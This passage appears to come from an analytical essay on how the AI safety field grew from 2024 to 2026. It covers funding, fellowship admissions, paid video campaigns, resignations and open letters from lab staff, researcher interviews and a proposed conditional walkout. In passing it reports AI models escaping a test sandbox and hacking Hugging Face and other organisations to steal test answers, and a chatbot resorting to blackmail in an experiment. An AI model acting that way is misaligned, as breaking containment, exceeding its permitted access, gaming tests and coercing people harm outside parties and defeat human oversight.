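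Money doesn't lead directly to research either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, compares funding with papers on different approaches to safety from 2005 to June 2026 and finds that money and research attention rarely coincide, with one tending to follow the other by years. If donors often fund subjects that researchers have already taken up, then some of the funding results from researchers entering the field rather than causing them to enter.

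### Places or applicants

Mentors ranked more applicants for MATS's summer 2026 cohort than the programme had places for, and it could have filled 50% more places with people a mentor wanted. Some of the applicants it had already rejected may also have been suitable. MATS sent mentors 118 extra applicants despite their low scores, and mentors ranked 11% of them, compared with 24% of all applicants who reached that stage.

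The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for research on AI systems that accept correction, gave grants to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, according to Manifund. That is a smaller share than the Future of Life Institute funded in its 2015 competition.

Acceptance rates exaggerate the shortage of places. If 2,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, with 100 places in each, every programme accepts 5%. But if nobody takes two places, 500 people, or 25%, get one. Each programme's rate falls as more programmes open and it becomes easier to apply to all of them. Low rates also don't show how many of the rejected applicants could have done good research.

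Safety research did not seem short of money by 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes grants for a few large donors, recommended $63 million in its main round, more than double the top of its own estimate. MATS was not short of mentors either, and accepted only 27% of those who applied to supervise its winter 2026 cohort. Kidd thinks the field has too few strong founders, grantmakers and institution-builders to grow faster, and that this shortage has made its programmes and jobs highly elite. He runs one of those programmes, which may influence his view, but his explanation is consistent with ample money and crowded programmes.

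MATS has responded by running three fellowships a year instead of two. At 120 fellows each, that would raise its yearly places from 240 to 360. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began offering founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. If Kidd is right, alarm will bring the most people into the field when it leads an experienced manager to start an organisation with 20 jobs. Another 1,000 student applicants for the existing places might improve the quality of those chosen, but would barely change their number.

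Courses don't have the same limit. BlueDot Impact says that hundreds of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. If "hundreds" means between 300 and 900, that is 3% to 9% of everyone it has trained. Far more people take the courses than go on to work on safety, though many of them probably wanted only to understand the subject.

### Paying for public attention

By 2026 some of the money was going toward raising public alarm about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for online video makers, who had to devote 60% of their output during that time to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects on AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month, enough to cover the monthly stipends and maximum computing budgets of about four technical fellows at MATS.

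Paid video can reach a large audience. In 2025 and 2026, all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total, while a single video it paid someone else to make got 1.6 million. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

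These campaigns target the public and, through the public, politicians. They may affect researchers quite differently. A title with "murder" in it would probably put off researchers like those in Gates and Burns's reading study, but nobody has measured how AI researchers respond to the videos, and most may never watch one.

Paid campaigns also make the effect of alarm harder to measure. If the same donors pay for videos in March and fellowships in June, alarm and entry into the field will rise together even if no fellow has watched a video. The campaigns can draw people out of research as well. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, founded Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control. He later decided that there was plenty of such research and that the field needed people to explain it, and he now spends time on public communication.

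### How people first become interested

The most direct way to compare these influences would be to ask safety researchers when they first became interested in the subject and whether a news story, a book, a friend or a course prompted that interest. The MATS alumni survey instead covered how the fellowship had helped people who were already interested enough to apply.

The way programmes recruit is some evidence of what works, because organisers have an incentive to learn which methods bring good applicants. When MATS widened its advertising in 2023, it put more effort into student groups, which had recently grown, than into video. Reuben asked readers to recommend the ERA:AI fellowship to suitable people personally, because a recommendation makes people more likely to apply "even if they have already heard of the opportunity". But organisers tend to look for people near the field, and would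 not easily notice someone who first became interested through a newspaper years earlier.

Personal contact also seems to have had some effect, since a minority of the researchers Gates interviewed later reported acting on the interviews. Headlines may prepare people for such conversations. A student who has read that Hinton is worried might be more willing to attend a friend's reading group, and would then name the friend if asked how she got involved.

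MATS already has material that could help show whether public alarm leads people to apply. Applicants describe their motivation in the first stage, so MATS could count how many mention a news story, a resignation or a public letter, and compare the round that closed on 6 September 2026 with the next one. Applicants write what they think selectors want to read, and few would admit that a viral post had changed their plans, but this bias should be about the same in both rounds.

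## Resignations and open letters from inside AI companies, 2024 to 2026

While students competed for places in safety research, some employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, were resigning and publicly explaining why. The most famous warnings of 2014 came mostly from outside the field. In 2023 they came from Hinton, who had just left Google, and from executives who signed a nonprofit's statement. From 2024 on, more of them came from the labs' own staff.

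| Date | Warning | Main complaint | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI | OpenAI puts products ahead of safety | 6.1 million views |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic | The world is in peril, and values give way to pressure | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| July 2026 | Staff of several labs publish a letter | The world has no means of slowing AI down | More than 1,100 signatures |
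| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Both of his employers are racing towards superintelligence | More than 100 million views |

Leike's post and Coxon's, which Lichtenberg, who collected the view counts, calls nearly identical, have quite different implications for a colleague deciding what to do next. Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Someone who agrees with him can look for a company with better priorities, and Leike was working at Anthropic by 2026. Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic and left the industry.

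The resignation letter from Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, was harder to act on. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes his complaint that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, which covers several departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI around that time, calls the letter cryptic and says he didn't specify why he was leaving.

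### The July letter

The July letter came out 12 days after news of an incident at OpenAI. The company had been testing the hacking ability of two models in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the models broke out and attacked Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test, although nobody had told them to. Anthropic then searched for similar cases and found that its own models had hacked into three organisations, starting as early as April.

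On 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would let the world control the speed of such research. The letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,300 by September.

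The request was mild, because the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested the regulatory climate might explain it. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and government officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models.

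Signing was also fairly safe, at least at some companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An Anthropic engineer risked little by signing a letter that her chief executive also signed, so the letter is better evidence of stated concern than of willingness to take personal risks over it. The letter may have mattered more as a way for staff to learn what their colleagues thought. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it helped "establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

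Many of the signatories were the kind of insiders AI researchers had found missing from the warnings of 2014. Amodei, Chris Olah and Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ten years earlier. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement of 2023, but the chief scientist of Meta AI signed this letter. So did Matthew Rahtz, who as a student in Zürich in 2017 had found the warnings about AI somewhat overwhelming. By 2026 he was a research engineer at Google who had spent three years evaluating what AI systems can do, and he wrote that the recent pace of progress had still been a shock. His early unease evidently did not drive him out of the field, though he doesn't say whether it led him to work on evaluations.

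### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who backed him

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, posted his resignation from Anthropic on the evening of 8 September in the United States (9 September in Europe). *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. *The Bhutanese*, reprinting an interview from *TIME*, notes that most prominent researchers who left with public warnings had worked on safety, whereas Coxon had helped build the capabilities he now feared. He told *TIME* that he had concluded progress was speeding up and was not under control, and that no single breakthrough had prompted his decision.

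*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the labs' safety research was too weak for the pressure it was under. Researchers could see the danger, he said, but kept going because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Nolan quotes him comparing his two employers. Staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", he said, while those at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

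Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

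Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a similar one from the 2022 ESPAI, in which the typical respondent put the chance of catastrophe from losing control of AI at 10%. But Hubinger meant the next ten years, and the survey question had no deadline, so his estimate is considerably more pessimistic than the typical researcher's. Everyone who publicly backed Coxon here also works on safety or has done so for years, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the colleagues who trained models beside him think.

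Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior people see more of a company's plans, which could make them more concerned, but they may also feel freer to voice their worries. An anonymous survey inside the labs would be needed to separate these explanations.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people read Hubinger's reply either as a blunder or as fear marketing before Anthropic's stock-market launch. Marketing is an unlikely motive for Coxon, who told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. It is harder to rule out for people who stayed, but a company seeking investors gains little when its own alignment lead announces that it has no plan for the problem he was hired to solve.

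### Why this warning spread

Neither seniority nor novelty explains the response to Coxon. Coxon was less senior than Leike or Sharma, and Pachocki had published his own warning about racing towards self-improving AI the Sunday before.

Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres had prepared the audience. People who already resent the industry over their power bills don't need much persuading that it is reckless. Polls showed opinion on data centres shifting from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. On 18 July, protesters gathered at 142 places in 42 states. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices.

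Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, puts more emphasis on that summer's news and on how Coxon made his announcement. The Hugging Face attack and AI's solution of a famous fluid-flow problem had made outsiders take AI more seriously. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal*, and a well-known forecaster of AI catastrophe appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic coordination and doubts that anyone involved expected the result. Axios gives much of the credit to Hubinger, who confirmed the accusation while still an employee.

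These explanations were made after the event, and all of them could be partly right. If luck also played a role, as in the availability cascades Kuran and Sunstein describe, the same announcement made again might have drawn little attention.

Public opinion of AI seems to have changed much less than public attention to it. The Center for AI Safety cites a survey published in June in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll published a month after Coxon's post, in which 64% thought the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The questions may have differed, but a large shift would probably have shown up anyway. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in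 September that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

Reach is also an unreliable measure of the effect on researchers. There are perhaps tens of thousands of them, and many follow one another online. Leike's 6.1 million views were probably enough to reach most researchers who cared about the subject, and the next 100 million views went largely to other people. Coxon's post could still affect researchers through questions from their relatives, students and funders, but its effect probably isn't 16 times as large as Leike's.

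### Whether to leave

The argument that followed was often about three decisions at once: whether to do safety research, whether to do it inside a frontier lab, and whether to speak publicly. Hubinger, who does safety research, stayed at Anthropic and spoke publicly. Coxon did not do safety research, and his departure left one fewer person building more capable models. Joe Benton kept doing safety work but left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems.

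In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition more than any one company. He argues that every frontier lab invests too little in safety because it would lose too much by falling behind, and he says Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. If he is right, moving from a careless lab to a careful one, as Leike did, would not solve the problem, because the careful lab faces the same competition.

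On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work." He wrote that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find a fix in time, but he could not keep this up once ChatGPT appeared. He called his earlier thinking motivated reasoning. His experience suggests that a large salary could similarly bias people in labs who have a good argument for staying, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

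Staying has several arguments in its favour:

- Many at Anthropic believe that no rival would act as responsibly, so the safest outcome is for Anthropic to get there first. Coxon reported this view in order to reject it.
- Pachocki argued that making future AI safe will require more powerful AI. If so, part of the research has to happen where the most powerful models are.
- Staff see models before the public does. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) thought this a reason to take their fears seriously, and a researcher who leaves gives up that view.
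- Hubinger believes that Anthropic is "trying its best", which would make it a reasonable place to keep working even without a plan.

The effect of safety researchers' resignations depends largely on who replaces them. Suppose that ten of a lab's 40 safety researchers leave for independent organisations. If the lab hires ten equally good people, outside oversight improves and the lab loses only time. That seems possible, since MATS alone had more applicants whom a mentor wanted than it had places. But if the replacements know less, or are less willing to argue with management, the lab's safety work gets worse when the risk is highest. No safety work stops when capabilities researchers leave, but the easier they are to replace, the less their departure slows development.

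People who leave a lab can still do safety research. By the rough staff count of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together employed only about one in seven technical safety staff. Bengio's call is therefore little reason to avoid the field. It could even encourage people who had thought they could only do safety work at a frontier lab.

### What researchers said in interviews

The researchers who speak publicly are an unrepresentative sample, because outsiders don't hear from those who are worried but quiet, or content and busy. Interviews get closer to these researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people about automating AI research, held in August and September 2025, a year before Coxon's post. The interviewers, who included the David Krueger whose memories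 of the early years appear above, promised the participants anonymity.

Seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits and other companies. Twenty participants named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks of AI. Most described a similar path towards it, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project and finally runs whole projects. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck at that point, and thought "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

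Academics were more sceptical than lab staff that this would lead to explosive growth. One possible explanation is that lab staff have seen stronger models and know how much of their own work those models do. Another is that people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join a lab, and then spend their days with others who expect it too. Lambert favours something like the second. He writes that people at the labs, especially Anthropic, "operate with a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. The four former employees could help to separate the explanations, since they no longer see unreleased models but may have kept the beliefs, though four people are too few to settle the question.

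The figure of 20 out of 25 isn't a reliable estimate for the whole profession. The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) agreed. They found 15 participants through papers and workshops, many of them on self-improving AI or closely related subjects, and 10 through recommendations and contacts from the MATS fellowship. People who have published on a danger, or on a technology others call dangerous, have usually thought about it more than most.

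Almost all participants favoured measures to make companies more transparent, but they were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI crosses them. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems for their own use. They worried that power would concentrate in a few hands and that nobody outside could see the progress being made. Some of those who named automated research as a severe risk worked at companies trying to achieve it, so people can fear an outcome for a long time while doing work that may bring it closer.

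A larger survey followed the September wave. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That would be a stronger position than wanting more safety research, because it would require the field to give something up. The figure is hard to use without the exact wording, the sample and the response rate. If 40% of researchers held this view and were 1.6 times as likely as others to reply, the survey would report 52%. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two rather different opinions. Without an earlier round for comparison, the result can't show that September's alarm changed anyone's mind.

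### A walkout on conditions

Many worried researchers think that resigning alone would achieve nothing. To address this, a May 2026 forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed that each researcher promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees of every frontier lab made the same promise. The idea was inspired by a moratorium in synthetic biology, where researchers gave up work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

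A website would check each person's employment and keep the names secret until enough people had signed. Until then it would publish only a running total for each lab, without naming the lab. Participants could go on holiday, take unpaid leave, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. The proposal would have moved some capabilities researchers into safety work, if only for a few months.

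The author also argued that the public may take comfort from the fact that the people who know AI best keep building it. This argument applies to researchers who stay as well as those who walk out, because a worried researcher who keeps her job may reassure people without meaning to.

The condition would be difficult to meet because any one lab could block it. The post lists seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each independently had an 80% chance of reaching N signatures, the chance of all seven doing so would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Dropping the two Chinese companies would raise this to 33%, but American researchers might then refuse to stop while their Chinese rivals continued.

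Participants could also lose their jobs for signing, and foreign staff on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. People in Chinese labs might face worse than dismissal. The author saw no way to verify a work email address without some risk that an employer would find out.

The author wanted to begin by surveying lab employees on whether they would accept any version of the pledge and, if not, why. The post did not include such a survey, and the author was not in a position to lead the project. The only feedback beneath the post was one exchange, in which a commenter objected that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers, and that a year's pause would need to include people from xAI because less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind. The author conceded that researchers might be losing their power to slow AI development.

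The proposal therefore offers no evidence about how many would join, but it does describe the kind of question that would give better evidence than ESPAI's. Zhang and colleagues asked in 2019 whether researchers would resign over autonomous weapons, but nobody has published a comparable figure for frontier AI research at the labs. A count of confidential pledges, each tied to a real job, would be harder to dismiss than survey answers.

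### The opposition

Political opposition in 2026 was mainly to slowing AI development, and only indirectly to safety research. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. Critics in China called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought agreement could be even harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

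Companies objected too. Four days before the July letter appeared, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted a letter from more than 50 companies in favour of models that anyone can download. The Center for AI Safety reads that letter as a response to threats against Chinese models, so it probably wasn't a reaction to alarm about extinction. Mark Zuckerberg came closer to responding to that alarm when he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that it seemed dangerous to think safety required "an extreme concentration of power".

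Neither Trump nor Zuckerberg asked anyone to stop studying how AI fails, and a government that wants to beat China may even want models that obey it. The more likely danger for safety researchers is that officials and managers will take "safety" as a request to slow down and become reluctant to fund it, although funding for the field was still growing strongly in 2026.

The word "doomer" makes the same confusion easier among researchers. In autumn 2025, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* described headlines full of warnings from AI "doomers", many of whom were building the systems themselves. She contrasted them with the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which few researchers named existential risk as their main worry. The label covers a forecaster who expects everyone to die, Hubinger with his 10% estimate, and an engineer who wants better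 tests before the next release. A student who doesn't want to be called a doomer may therefore also avoid jobs like the engineer's.

Lambert is the most useful of the September critics because he objected to the coverage but not to safety. He considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. But he thinks AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or biological attacks, are worth debating, and that it would be harmful to throw out the whole discussion because they haven't happened yet.

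Lambert's main technical disagreement is about self-improving AI. The usual argument is that AI tools already speed up AI research and beat people at some tasks, so they will keep improving themselves until they beat people at everything relevant. Lambert expects "lossy" self-improvement, in which the slowest part of the work limits the overall gain. Suppose AI does 70% of the work of building a model ten times as fast, while people do the other 30% at their old speed. The project then takes 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37 of the original time, so it is about 2.7 times as fast. Those who expect an intelligence explosion would reply that AI will take over the remaining 30% as well. Lambert thinks today's models are too weak in intuition and creativity for their success in mathematics and programming to imply this.

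This dispute is about a forecast, and someone on either side of it could do safety research. Lambert reports that several factions in AI scapegoated Coxon and picked at his account's metadata and his private life. Lambert defends Coxon as sincere and says that a substantial group at the labs, though perhaps not a majority, hold similar views. A researcher who watched those personal attacks might well decide to say nothing but continue the same safety project.

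### Effects on willingness, documented and predicted

The best-documented effect of Coxon's post is that it prompted other people to speak. Hubinger and Marks were responding to him. Benton had meant to explain his own departure eventually, and he wrote that Coxon's resignation "made me want to say more now". The order of events is easy to mistake in Benton's case. He had left Anthropic about two weeks before Coxon did, so the post affected when he spoke but did not cause him to leave.

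Later statements are harder to attribute to Coxon. In October, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Coxon may have encouraged some of them, but they were also responding to a series of security incidents and wanted companies to make such breaches public. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training before the post appeared, partly because of the incidents and the July letter.

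Most of the other effects are still only hoped for or feared. A commentary in Fortune (2026) credited Coxon with creating an opening for researchers who felt uncomfortable, but said his message could have been more valuable. Coxon urged lab staff to "call for different conditions", and Bengio urged those who put safety first to leave. None of this shows how many left, how many moved into safety research, or how many decided against a career in it.

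Counting departures would be a start, but the count could mislead. A company with 2,000 employees that normally loses 10% of them a year will see about 17 people leave in an average month. After a famous resignation, reporters will look for more, and someone who was leaving anyway may mention safety in a farewell post when they would not have done so before. A useful count would include people who left without posting anything, compare the total with earlier months, and record what each person did next.
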